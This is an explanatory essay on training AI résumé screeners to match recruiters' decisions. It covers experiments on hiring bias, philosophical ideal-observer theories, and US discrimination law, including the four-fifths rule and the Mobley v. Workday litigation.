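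When the résumés differed by three qualifications, most models chose the stronger one more than 95% of the time. When they differed by one, the rate was 87 to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4, 83 to 90% for GPT-5, and only 44 to 50% for Llama 3.3 70B, depending on which model had written the résumés. Most errors were abstentions, and it was uncommon for a model to choose the weaker candidate. A screener that must answer "advance" or "reject" can't abstain, so some of these abstentions would become wrong decisions. Castleman and colleagues also altered real résumés from an online forum in the same way, and the models' scores on those were nine points lower on average.

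Castleman and colleagues also made the same models choose between two equally qualified candidates. GPT-5 selected Black and white men and women at nearly equal rates, while several other models chose white men least often. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at finding the stronger candidate but was among the models with unequal rates, so a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

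A screener may also respond to how a résumé is written. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented the same facts about each in five ways, such as bullet points, paragraphs or prose polished by AI. The best of six small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs, but changing only the presentation changed its result on 30% of pairs. These models are old and small, so the figures probably overstate the problem for current ones. Simple keyword matching changed its result only about 4% of the time but was no better than chance at finding the stronger candidate.

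A pass/fail decision may hide differences in quality. *Can AI Judge You?* tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, after experts had checked which version of each résumé was stronger. The models showed little or no bias in response to names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste. But their numerical scores generally reflected a change in qualifications better than their pass/fail answers did. This is partly expected, since an improvement that doesn't move an applicant across the threshold leaves a pass/fail answer unchanged.

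An employer can use pairs like these to check whether a debiased screener ranks B's applicants poorly, which can happen even when both groups are interviewed at the same rate. After raising B's rate from 45% to 60%, the employer could take résumés from B, add or remove a relevant qualification, and see whether the stronger version scores higher as reliably as it does in A. If the stronger version scores higher less reliably in B, the screener is giving some of the additional 75 interviews to the wrong people.

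## Could the target be the decisions people would make under better conditions?

The corrections in the previous section mostly start from decisions that recruiters made quickly, one application at a time, with the applicant's name in view, and then try to remove the resulting bias. An employer could instead ask what its recruiters would decide in better conditions. It could test this by improving the conditions, giving recruiters a sample of old applications and recording their new decisions. It could also reason about what they would decide if they knew everything relevant, had no prejudice or had thought the matter through. Nobody can create these ideal conditions, but philosophers have long used them to define what is good or right.

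### Judging candidates side by side

A recruiter who sees a single application has nothing to compare it with, and may fall back on beliefs about the applicant's group. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) tested this with American college students in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*. 180 students did two rounds of a task, either adding two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters, and 554 acted as employers. The employers learned a candidate's sex and first-round score, then chose whether to be paid according to that candidate's second-round score or that of someone drawn at random from the pool. The pool's average was 10, and the candidates on offer had scored 10 or 9. Some employers saw one candidate, while others saw a man and a woman together, one with each score.

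Men and women did about equally well at both tasks. But in arithmetic, 65% of the employers who saw only a man with 9 points chose him, while 44% of those who saw only a woman with 10 points chose her. When employers saw these two candidates together, 57% chose the woman and 3% chose the man. Over both tasks, about 51% of employers picked the weaker candidate when judging candidates separately and about 8% when judging them side by side. Having three options instead of two explains less than half of this drop, since random choice would have lowered the rate only from 50% to 33%.

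In a control experiment, Bohnet and colleagues told employers the second-round score itself, which left nothing to guess. The preference for men in arithmetic and women in word search disappeared, so the employers seem to have acted on mistaken beliefs and not on dislike. The paper models those beliefs with a weighted average:

$$\text{expected score} = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

Here $x$ is the candidate's first score, $\theta$ is the average the employer expects from the candidate's sex, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the individual's own score. Suppose $\alpha$ is one half and the employer expects men to average 11 and women 9. A man who scored 9 then has an expected score of 10, while a woman who scored 10 has an expected score of only 9.5. If seeing that she outscored him leads the employer to believe that the averages for men and women differ by half a point instead of two, his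 expected score becomes about 9.6 and hers about 9.9, so she now ranks above him.

On this account, the benefit depends on which candidates appear together, because a pair that fits the stereotype would strengthen it. Bohnet and colleagues offer another explanation, that comparison prompts people to reason instead of following a first impression. In that case, comparison should help with any pair. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

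There is also evidence from real decisions. In *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure*, Masters-Waage, Madera and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,804 promotion cases at six US universities. In about half of them, the department was considering more than one candidate for the same rank in the same year. When a department considered only one candidate, the share of negative votes was 10 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic candidates than for white and Asian candidates. When it considered several, there was no gap. Most of the change came from fewer votes against Black and Hispanic candidates, but the share of negative votes for white and Asian candidates also rose by about three points.

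Candidates were not randomly assigned to be considered alone or together, though the two groups had similar publication records and years in their posts. The effect did not appear in the share of unanimous votes, and the direct effect on final promotion decisions was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, few insiders expected the result. Of 285 professors who had served on promotion committees, 17% thought joint evaluation would help minority candidates and 43% thought separate evaluation would.

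An employer that collects decisions this way gets a ranking of applicants, which it still has to turn into "advance" and "reject" decisions. Recruiters can agree that one applicant is better than another but disagree about whether either deserves an interview.

### Hiding the applicant's identity from recruiters

Taking names off applications has sometimes improved hiring decisions. In *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007) found that women and people of non-Western origin became more likely to get an interview when parts of the city administration in Gothenburg, Sweden, did this. Women also received more job offers, but immigrants did not, perhaps because interviews reveal what the application form had hidden. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* reports that when Helsinki required anonymous applications for only some job titles,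 the city hired more people with foreign names, with no change in wages or in how long people stayed.

In France the same measure, anonymous résumés, hurt minority candidates. *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, from J-PAL, a network that runs randomised policy trials, describes an experiment by the state employment agency in 2009 and 2010. The agency invited firms with more than 50 employees, 62% of which accepted, and randomly chose which of their vacancies would receive anonymous résumés. With ordinary résumés, the interview rate of minority candidates (immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived areas) was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates. With anonymous ones, it was 13 points below. The firms that volunteered had apparently been favouring minority candidates already, which they couldn't do with anonymous résumés. They may also have been excusing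 gaps in a work history when they could see a likely reason for them. The government abandoned the policy in 2015.

Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, found a milder version of this in the Australian public service. More than 2,100 officials from 14 agencies each chose five of 16 invented candidates for a senior post. Some officials saw numbered CVs, and the others saw the same CVs with men's or women's names. A woman's name made a CV 2.9% more likely to be shortlisted than a number did, and a man's name made it 3.2% less likely. The Indigenous woman's CV gained most, becoming 22.2% more likely to be shortlisted when it carried her name. Officials may be more generous to minority candidates in a hypothetical task like this one, although the French firms were filling real jobs.

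Whether making job applications anonymous helps depends on how recruiters treated applicants before. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* distinguishes workplaces that discriminate against a group, favour it or treat it equally. A German trial with eight organisations produced results that fitted each case.

Anonymity can also hurt a group that employers don't intend to favour. *The Impact of Gender Information on Hiring Decisions* reports an online experiment with 4,674 people in which candidates announced a performance target and an employer used the targets to choose between a man and a woman. Women set lower targets than men of equal ability. Employers who knew the candidates' sex expected men to fall further short of their targets and adjusted for this. When employers didn't know, they took the targets at face value, and women were 8% less likely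 to be hired.

Hiding an applicant's group from recruiters isn't the same as making them impartial. An impartial recruiter could know that an applicant is a woman and use that fact only to interpret her claims correctly. In practice, an employer can't guarantee that recruiters will use the information only in this way, so it has to test by experiment whether showing or hiding it leads to better decisions.

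Better conditions have to do more than narrow the gap between groups. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes an experiment that also looked at quality, using papers submitted to an academic conference. Hiding authors' names removed the gap in acceptance between students and senior researchers, and reviewers' scores predicted later citations and publications as well as they did when names were visible.

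### Fixed questions and more time

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against set criteria. Without this structure, interviewers may not ask everyone the same questions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Recruiters Change Interview Questions Based on Applicant's Ethnicity, Researchers Find* describes recruiters who prepared different questions for applicants with Arabic names, with more about fitting in with the group and its culture and less about the job. Other recruiters considered such questions less useful.

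Erasmus University Rotterdam (2024) tested the effect of interview structure in a laboratory. 165 personnel professionals assessed videos of invented applicants who were equally suitable but differed in ethnic background. In unstructured interviews, the assessments depended partly on chance and partly on how motivated each professional was to be unbiased. In structured interviews, both influences disappeared. A related experiment replaced the usual CV with a standard form, which is closer to what an AI screener receives. The form seemed to reduce the influence of chance and of how far each professional saw themselves as equal to the applicants.

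Structure also seems to make interviews more accurate. A 2021 review by Sackett and colleagues ranked structured interviews first among selection methods, with an average correlation of 0.42 with job performance. Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* compares this with the older estimate of 0.51. Even a correlation of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained, so a panel working under the best known conditions will still make many mistakes.

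Large reforms of this kind are rare outside the laboratory. Mocanu (2023) studied one in Brazil's public sector, where a federal rule required more impartial hiring practices. Afterwards, women received higher scores, applied more often and were more likely to be hired.

The evidence for giving recruiters more time is weaker. Lerner and Bergman's recruiters were more accurate when they took longer than 45 seconds, but they chose how long to take. Kaya and Bogers found a similar pattern for gender balance in the records of a Danish job portal. Among recruiters who searched for themselves, women appeared in the search results they viewed at 0.69 times the rate of men, and recruiters contacted women at 0.81 times the rate of men. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny makes the outcome fairer. But nobody varied the time recruiters spent, and the first figure depends heavily on what the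 search engine returned, so recruiters may just have been undoing a skew in the search results. An employer that wants to approximate better conditions by giving recruiters more time should first test whether it helps its own recruiters.

### One application under five proposals

All these improvements are partial, because even a rested recruiter with a standard form doesn't know how the applicant would behave at work. Philosophers have imagined judges without such limits, and one example shows how their proposals differ. Suppose Clara, from group B, applies to coordinate a hospital ward. She has eight years of ward experience, a two-year gap in her work history and nothing on her application about dealing with patients' families. A recruiter spends half a minute on the application and clicks "reject".

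In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, has no personal interest in the matter or emotional attachment to it, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. The observer would know that Clara spent the two years caring for her father and how she would treat an angry relative, and would not count her group in itself for or against her. The observer would also know everything about the other applicants, so whether it approved of interviewing Clara would depend on who else applied.

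Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), started from the desires a person already has. He considered a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts available at the time, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. If Clara's recruiter distrusts group B because one hire from it walked out after a week, looking closely at the hospital's staffing figures might remove the distrust. But if the distrust is so deep-rooted that no facts can shift it, it passes Brandt's test, so full information won't necessarily remove prejudice.

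Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), treated the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. A recruiter who knew everything about Clara would have no use for a phone call with her, since it could reveal nothing new, but might well want the actual recruiter, who knows less, to make the call. An employer should therefore ask for advice suited to what its recruiters can know. Otherwise, the idealized answer to "Should we interview her?" could be "no" for every applicant.

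In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes how people can make their judgments and principles fit together. They set aside judgments made in haste, in fear or with something to gain, look for principles that explain the rest, and revise either the judgments or the principles when the two conflict. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium. Clara's recruiter might believe that gaps in a work history show unreliability, but also remember advancing a man who had spent two years in military service. The recruiter would have to change the principle or conclude that the man should have been rejected too. The recruiter might end up counting only unexplained gaps, and would then ask Clara about hers.

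Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) extends the idea from one person to everybody. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed giving a very powerful AI the goal of acting on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough. For Clara, one would extrapolate the wishes of all the hospital's recruiters, and arguably those of patients and applicants too. The screener would follow those wishes if they agreed. Otherwise it would naturally hold back, but a screener that must answer "advance" or "reject" can't do that, because failing to advance Clara is a rejection.

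### Can anyone speak for the ideal recruiter?

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that one mind could hold all the knowledge these theories require. Comparing two lives fully requires knowing what each is like from the inside, and some experiences exclude one another. For example, someone who knows the modern world well can't also know what life is like for a person who has never heard of it. Connie Rosati objected in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that so much information would change a person's character, so the changed person's wishes may have no authority over the original person.

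Both objections were aimed at theories of what makes a whole life go well, and a screening decision requires much less idealization. Clara's recruiter would benefit greatly from learning three or four facts, and could do so without becoming a different person. The objections become stronger as the recruiter is idealized further. A recruiter with no attachments, perfect imagination and knowledge of every applicant's life would be so unlike anyone at the hospital that it is unclear why the hospital should defer to that recruiter's choice of coordinators.

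Rosati's worry also suggests a practical test. An employer can show recruiters the decision they made in half a minute and the one they made after comparing applications carefully, and ask which they stand by. If the recruiters disown the more careful decision, the "better" conditions have replaced their judgment instead of improving it. An employer can't run this test on a hypothetical recruiter.

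In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies appealing to the desires people would have under better conditions. We normally prefer judgments made in good conditions because they are more likely to be correct, as when we read a clock in good light. But that reason applies only if there is a correct answer independent of anyone's judgment. There is no such answer on theories where informed desires *make* something good, and Enoch argued that without this reason the idealization is arbitrary. Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that people want things for what they are. Information lets their desires respond to the actual option instead of a mistaken picture of it, which is a reason to idealize that doesn't assume an independent standard.

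In hiring, each side is right about part of the decision. Whether Clara would keep accurate records is a fact, and a careful recruiter's opinion matters only as evidence of it. If the hospital could measure record-keeping fairly, it should train its screener on that measure instead of recruiters' opinions. Whether a ward needs clinical experience more than patience with families depends at least partly on what the hospital values. Measurements can show what follows from each choice, but people still have to decide which results they prefer. Sobel's reply is convincing for that part of the decision, and there is some reason to use what recruiters would choose if they were well informed as the target.

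### What remains to match

Suppose ten recruiters review Clara's application under their usual conditions, and four vote to advance her. The hospital then has each recruiter read it carefully on three separate days and counts each one's majority verdict. Finally, it shows them her application alongside several others and asks them to apply the same written criteria to every application.

| Recruiters | Usual conditions | After three careful readings | After comparison with others |
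|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Advance | Advance | Advance |
| 4 | Advance | Reject | Reject |
| 5 and 6 | Reject | Advance | Advance |
| 7 and 8 | Reject | Reject | Advance |
| 9 and 10 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| **Total for "advance"** | **4** | **5** | **7** |

Recruiters 5 and 6 had missed the line about her years on wards, and Recruiter 4 had clicked "advance" by mistake. The repeated readings correct these slips, though not perfectly. If a recruiter gives their considered verdict 80% of the time in a single reading, the majority of three independent readings will match that verdict about 90% of the time. When Recruiters 7 and 8 saw a weaker applicant from group A whom they would have advanced, they realized they had been holding group B to a higher standard. Half the panel changed their votes, but the total in favor of advancing her rose by only three because four recruiters switched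 to advancing her and Recruiter 4 switched to rejecting her.

The three recruiters who still say "reject" have read the same facts as the rest and treat both groups alike. They think a coordinator spends most of the day with worried families, while the other seven care more about clinical experience. A hospital could reasonably employ people with either opinion. If any distribution of human decisions is worth matching, this 70/30 split is the best choice, because it no longer contains the mistakes and prejudice that made the original 40/60 split a poor guide.

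For another applicant, the same process might remove all the disagreement. Suppose six of the ten recruiters would at first advance a man who has both long experience and warm letters from patients' families, and all ten would after the careful readings and the comparison. The initial disagreement was all error. A screener that copied it under the sampling rule would reject this man four times in ten for reasons that none of the recruiters would defend. Once informed people agree, the sampling rule and the majority rule give the same answer, and there is no disagreement for distributional pluralism to preserve.

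Philosophers differ on how often people would still disagree under better conditions. Firth's definition works best if all ideal observers react alike, but Brandt objected in the 1950s that observers with different upbringings might not. Rawls left open whether different people's reflections would lead them to the same principles. Yudkowsky's plan has the AI do less where disagreement persists. An employer can measure how much disagreement remains in its own case.

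Ten recruiters may agree because they learned the trade from the same manager and share a prejudice that persists however often they reread the application. The hospital can test for this by giving half of a larger panel the same application with a name from group A. If the vote splits 85/15 for that name and 70/30 for Clara's, some bias remains under the better conditions, even if the recruiters sincerely endorse their votes.

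Even if the panel is still split after reflection, the hospital doesn't have to decide Clara's case at random. Its managers could decide that patience matters more, write this into the criteria and ask the panel to vote again. Sometimes a disagreement persists only because management hasn't settled the question. The case for preserving the split is stronger when the hospital has considered the question and wants coordinators of both kinds.

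The measurement also takes a lot of recruiters' time. If ten recruiters each read 200 old applications three times, at two minutes per reading, they spend 200 hours before any side-by-side comparison. Even then, with only ten recruiters, a 70% share could reflect a true share anywhere from about 40 to 90% among recruiters in general. A model would then have to generalise from those 200 applications to thousands of others.

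### Describing the conditions without choosing the answer

Whoever describes the ideal conditions can steer the result. Before the panel votes on Clara, the hospital could mention that families have complained about rude staff on the ward, which would favour the three members who value patience. It could instead mention two recent clinical errors, which would favour the other seven. Both statements may be true and relevant. A fully informed panel would know both, but it would still hear one first, and someone would decide how much detail to give about each.

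The choice between named and anonymous applications can be exploited in the same way. A French firm could describe anonymous résumés as the impartial condition, or ordinary résumés as the informed one, since they let a recruiter see why somebody's career was interrupted. Both descriptions are defensible, but the gap in interview rates was 2.4 points in one condition and 13 in the other. A consultant who knew these figures could choose the condition that gave the preferred result and call it the ideal.

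Reasoning about ideal recruiters does not protect against this, because nobody can check the answer. If a vendor asks a language model what the hospital's recruiters would decide if they were wise and fully informed, the answer will be fluent but may reflect the model's own biases.

Measured decisions are harder to steer toward a preferred result if the employer sets the conditions before seeing any results. It can write down how long recruiters will have, what they will see and how their votes will be counted, then give the plan to someone outside the project. Hiscox and colleagues publicly registered their trial in advance, then reported a result that counted against the reform they were testing. Committing early works partly because people are bad at guessing how conditions will affect decisions. Most of the professors Masters-Waage and colleagues surveyed would have failed to steer decisions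 in the direction they intended.

The employer can also test whether its conditions are better by including pairs of résumés like those Castleman and colleagues gave language models, in which one is clearly stronger. If recruiters pick the stronger résumé more often under the new conditions, and do so equally reliably for both groups, the conditions have improved their judgment by a standard that doesn't depend on who advances. The employer can't use these pairs to decide whether patience should outweigh experience. The choice of conditions can still favour one side of that question, so the employer should publish the votes from before and after each change to let others see which changes affected the votes. It also has to decide who may set the conditions.

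## What does the law allow an employer to copy?

In the United States, the main legal limit on what an employer can train a screener to match is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It forbids employers with at least 15 employees to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws cover disability and, for people 40 and older, age. These laws regulate how employers treat applicants and don't specify which decisions a screener should match. An employer can violate Title VII in two ways.

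Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their group. A recruiter does this by rejecting an application because of a Black name, and so does an employer whose model takes race as an input and lowers the score for it. Accurate statistics about the group don't justify it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made women pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court found this unlawful, since many women don't live longer than the average man.

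Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court first recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress added rules for such claims to Title VII in 1991, as the National Law Review recounts. Duke Power had kept Black employees in its lowest-paid department until 1965, then began requiring a high-school diploma and passing test scores for better jobs. These requirements applied to everyone but excluded Black people far more often than white people, and the company hadn't shown that they were related to job performance.

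An applicant who brings a disparate-impact claim must first show that a particular practice caused the difference between groups. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that meets the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she writes that the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

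### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths guideline that developers often use as a limit comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 to help spot disparate impact. It rests on a simple ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The recruiters in the earlier example have rates of 60% for group A and 45% for group B, a ratio of 0.75, so they fail, and so does a sampling-rule screener that matches them. If the model's only input is the sports club, the sampling rule has rates of 53.9% and 51.1%, a ratio of 0.95, and passes. The majority rule has rates of 90% and 50%, a ratio of 0.56, and fails.

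Real discrimination can also pass the four-fifths rule. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The names alone caused this gap, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.92, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. To fail the rule, the Black contact rate would have had to fall below 20.1%, a gap of five points instead of 2.1.

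Under disparate treatment law, someone rejected because of her name has a claim even if her group's overall selection rate looks fine. The claim is hard to prove because she can't see what would have happened to the same application under another name.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of 2.1 percentage points passes when the two groups advance at rates of 25.1% and 23.0%, but fails when the rates are 10% and 7.9%, because the ratio is then 0.79. An employer that advances 95% of A and 80% of B passes with a ratio of 0.84, even though it rejects members of B four times as often.

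Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if it rests on very few applicants. A ratio above 0.8 therefore doesn't make a screener lawful, and an employer whose screener falls below 0.8 can still defend it by showing business necessity.

An employer also can't make up for a biased first screen later in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black and 80% of white candidates for promotion passed a written test. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones and argued that the final result was fair. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the people who had failed the test had still lost their chance at promotion.

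### "The model only does what our recruiters did"

Accurately copying recruiters' past decisions is not a defence under Title VII. If the recruiters discriminated, an employer who argues that the screener matches them comes close to admitting that it discriminates too. The Supreme Court wrote in *Griggs* that even a neutral practice is unlawful if it operates to "freeze" the effects of earlier discrimination and is not justified by the job. A screener trained on a biased record can have this effect.

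An employer might argue instead that agreement with experienced recruiters shows the screener is job-related. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper company defended its hiring tests by showing that scores correlated with supervisors' rankings of employees. The Supreme Court was unconvinced, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had based their rankings on. Matching recruiters has the same weakness, because it shows only that the screener measures what the recruiters responded to. The employer still has to show that this is related to the job. Lerner and Bergman's recruiters were right 55% of the time, so agreement with them would be weak evidence.

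Better evidence would link the screener's scores to later performance, using a measure that is fair to both groups. But an applicant could also use this kind of evidence to argue that the employer should have adopted a less harmful alternative, such as a model like Li and colleagues' exploring algorithm. That algorithm beat the recruiters on both hiring rate and diversity, even without data on race or sex.

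Copying may also make discrimination easier to challenge in court. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, largely because local managers had made pay and promotion decisions at their own discretion, which left the women no common practice to challenge. A company that replaces its managers with one model trained on their decisions may create that common practice.

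Intent is harder to establish. A model that picks up a proxy by itself has no motive, and an employer that never examined its records may not know they are biased. But an employer that measured the bias and copied it anyway would find it much harder to deny that it meant to treat the groups differently. This gives employers an incentive not to check their records for bias, although ignorance doesn't protect them from disparate-impact claims.

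Some states have begun to bar employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Connecticut has had such a law in effect since October 1, 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### When the correction is itself unequal treatment

An employer that tries to remove the bias can also break the law. Title VII protects members of every group, so a member of A who loses an interview because the employer adjusted for group membership can sue for disparate treatment.

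The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The Black and Hispanic pass rates were 0.54 and 0.34 times the white rate, far below four fifths. No Black candidate scored high enough for an immediate promotion to either rank. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. A group of firefighters, all but one of them white, then sued the city.

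They won by five votes to four. The majority held that discarding the results because of the race of the people who had done well was disparate treatment. To justify it, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The low ratios weren't enough, because the exams appeared to be job-related and the city had no good evidence that it had refused to use an equally valid alternative.

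An employer is in much the same position as New Haven if it runs its screener on real applicants, dislikes the shortlist and produces another with more members of B. But the majority also said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer could therefore train several models, compare them on old applications and choose one that predicts performance well with a small gap between groups. The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that considering race in this way when building a model is not automatically disparate treatment, because no applicant has a right to be judged by the version the employer rejected.

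Kim's distinction fits what the Court wrote and gives an employer good reason to test a screener for bias before deploying it. But *Ricci* concerned a conventional exam, and it is uncertain how judges would apply it to a model that an employer retrains every few months, with each new version replacing one already used on applicants.

Since 1991, Title VII has also prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a court considers an AI screener to be such a test, an employer can't add 15 points to the estimated chances of everyone in a racial group, even if an experiment has shown that its recruiters lowered that group's chances by 15 points. It also couldn't use separate cut-offs to bring two racial groups to a common rate of 52.5%.

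Reweighting old decisions by race is easier to defend, since the finished model can give identical applications the same score whatever the applicant's race. But the developer has still used race to choose the weights, so some legal risk remains. The risk is greater if an exploring algorithm gives an applicant a bonus partly because few people of that race have been interviewed, because race then affects the score directly. The safest corrections change what the screener measures, for example by dropping a requirement unrelated to the job.

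Some employers have gone further and adopted voluntary affirmative-action plans. The Supreme Court allowed certain plans in 1979 and 1987, and the EEOC's guidance explained the conditions, including that a plan be temporary and narrowly tailored. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew this guidance on June 30, 2026. The two rulings still stand, but an employer that relies on them no longer has the agency's support.

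### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case about AI screening is against a vendor, Workday, whose software handles job applications for other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017, all without success. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His complaint alleges that Workday's tools reflect employers' biases and rely on biased training data, so the case is partly about copying past decisions.

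In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that it merely supplies software. Judge Rita Lin noted that the federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. She found Mobley had plausibly alleged that customers let Workday's tools reject candidates or recommend them for the next stage, which is traditionally the employer's job. By contrast, she wrote, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40 wouldn't be liable, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

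Lin also found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a task to a person from delegating it to software. If the law made that distinction, she reasoned, an employer could escape liability by using an algorithm to hire. She imagined a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool don't know this, so without liability for agents, it seems nobody would be held responsible for the intentional discrimination.

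In the same order, Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed because an allegation of biased training data was enough to support them. It wasn't enough to support the claims of intentional discrimination, which Lin dismissed because Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for applicants to join the age claim as a group, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday then argued that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants in this way. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, HR Dive reports, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the ruling early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

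On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss two further sets of claims, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The first set, under California law, can proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. That law would make Workday liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable, and applicants in other states may be able to rely on the same law. The second is a disability claim, in which the plaintiff alleges that the tools can use medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, as proxies for illness. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim, mainly because the plaintiff didn't have permission to add it.

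The court must next decide who can sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from November 10. In them, Workday opposed nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability, and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, that each customer sets up the features differently, and that recruiters make the decisions. The hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027.

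Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because people mostly join such a lawsuit after being turned down, and a useful comparison would include applicants who got through. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate, and the orders so far decide only which claims may go ahead.

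### Federal policy in 2026

Courts still apply disparate impact, but the federal government is trying to narrow it. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop relying on the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, declared the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact unconstitutional, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. In the office's view, unequal results should lead to liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

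The argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. Justice Antonin Scalia raised the same conflict in his separate opinion in *Ricci*, predicting a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Former EEOC leaders replied that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion, and that the *Ricci* majority had already reconciled the two parts of Title VII. They also objected that the government gave no evidence that employers respond to disparate-impact law by making race-based decisions.

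The opinion would make a screener that copies past hiring decisions much easier to defend. According to the Justice Department's summary, an employer only needs to show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or helps serve a valid business purpose. Saving recruiters' time might be enough. Even under the opinion, a screener that reproduces deliberate discrimination could be unlawful, because the unequal results would be evidence of intent.

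The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and is neither a court ruling nor a change to the statute. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. An employer could therefore still lose in court if it stops checking its screener because the federal government has lost interest.

The guidelines may soon be repealed. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its proposed repeal to the White House for review. The government's schedule projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when the law firm Ogletree described the plan. Repeal would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule and of the instructions for proving that a test is job-related. It wouldn't change the text of Title VII,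 and courts could still use the four-fifths ratio or ordinary tests of statistical significance.

### New York City, the states and the European Union

Other governments have written rules specifically for automated hiring. Some regulate the data used to train the screener, some regulate its effects on applicants, and others only require employers to disclose certain information.

| Law | Limits the target or training data | Limits the result | Requires disclosure |
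|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | No | Yes |
| California's civil-rights regulations | No | Yes | Mainly record-keeping |
| Illinois's 2024 amendment | Only by barring ZIP codes as a proxy | Yes | Yes |
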